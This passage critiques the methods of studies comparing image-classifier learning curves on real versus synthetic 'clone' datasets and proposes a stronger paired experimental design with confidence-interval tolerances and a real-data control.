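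Step counts also depend on the training recipe. Early in training, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point, so the 50 steps for ResNet18 are specific to one recipe. The accuracy at which two curves separate is easier to compare between recipes, because it doesn't change if both networks simply learn more slowly. Refinetti and colleagues report the steps but not these accuracies.

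The scale of a plot's time axis affects what a reader notices. On a logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 78,200, the first 50 steps take up 35% of the width. Suppose a clone-trained network is always 20 steps behind the baseline. The delay would be obvious at step 50 but narrower than the printed line at step 2,000, so the curves would seem to merge although the delay never changed. On a linear axis, the whole Gaussian stage would be too close to the left edge to see.

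The choice of measure also matters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a dispute over whether abrupt gains in ability are artefacts of measures such as exact-match accuracy, which can jump while the model's probabilities improve smoothly. An image classifier's confidence in the right label can also change before its answer does, so loss curves may separate earlier than accuracy curves. Refinetti and colleagues plot both loss and accuracy but state their result in terms of accuracy.

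Accuracy at a given step also varies between runs. If it varies by 1 percentage point, the difference between two averages of three runs has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points, so two curves could appear to agree when the true difference is 2 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that language models trained from different random seeds usually acquire capabilities at similar stages, but that some runs differ substantially. Such exceptions would be easy to miss with only three runs, particularly if they all start from the same weights.

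### A stronger design

The design below addresses most of these problems. It is a proposal that none of the clone studies has carried out in full.

1. Choose ten sets of initial weights. From each, train one network on every dataset, with the same sequence of labels and the same random crops, and compare only networks that share a start.
2. Fix a tolerance before training, for example 1 percentage point. Count two curves as agreeing at a step if the 90% confidence interval for their average difference lies between −1 and +1, as diverging if it lies wholly outside that range, and as undecided otherwise.
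3. Train a control on a second sample of real images. A clone can hardly be expected to match the baseline better than fresh photographs do.
4. Test every network on held-out images from every dataset, at every checkpoint.
5. Store all the individual answers, and also test the networks on images with conflicting cues.

If the paired differences vary by 1 point from start to start, ten pairs give an interval of about ±0.6 points. Any observed difference below 0.4 points would then count as agreement. With three pairs, the interval would be about ±1.7 points, so no result could count as agreement at the same tolerance.

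CIFAR-10 is slightly too small for the control, because halving its training set would leave 2,500 images per class, fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of a colour image. CIFARNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, would work better. Its 20,000 images per class could provide two real samples of 9,000 each, with 2,000 left for testing. The experimenter would fit the clones to one sample and keep the other for the control.

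The fourth step produces a grid of 25 curves from two real samples, an isotropic clone, a full-covariance clone and a generative clone. Nakkiran and colleagues published such a grid for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5m, but only for fully trained networks. The grid contains the train-on-clone test, the test-on-clone test and each network's accuracy on new images from its own training distribution. That accuracy helps explain why a network trained on a clone fails on photographs. If the network also does badly on new images from the clone, it has not yet learned the clone, or the clone's labels are poor. If it does well on those images but badly on photographs, the clone lacks something important, or what the network learned transfers poorly.

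Apart from making the clones, this would take little computation. Ten starts on each of five datasets make 50 runs, but 5,000 steps per run would cover all the divergences reported for ResNet18. The total, 250,000 steps, is about that of three of Refinetti and colleagues' full training runs. The learning rate should still follow the schedule of a full run, because compressing that schedule into 5,000 steps would change the training the experiment is meant to examine.
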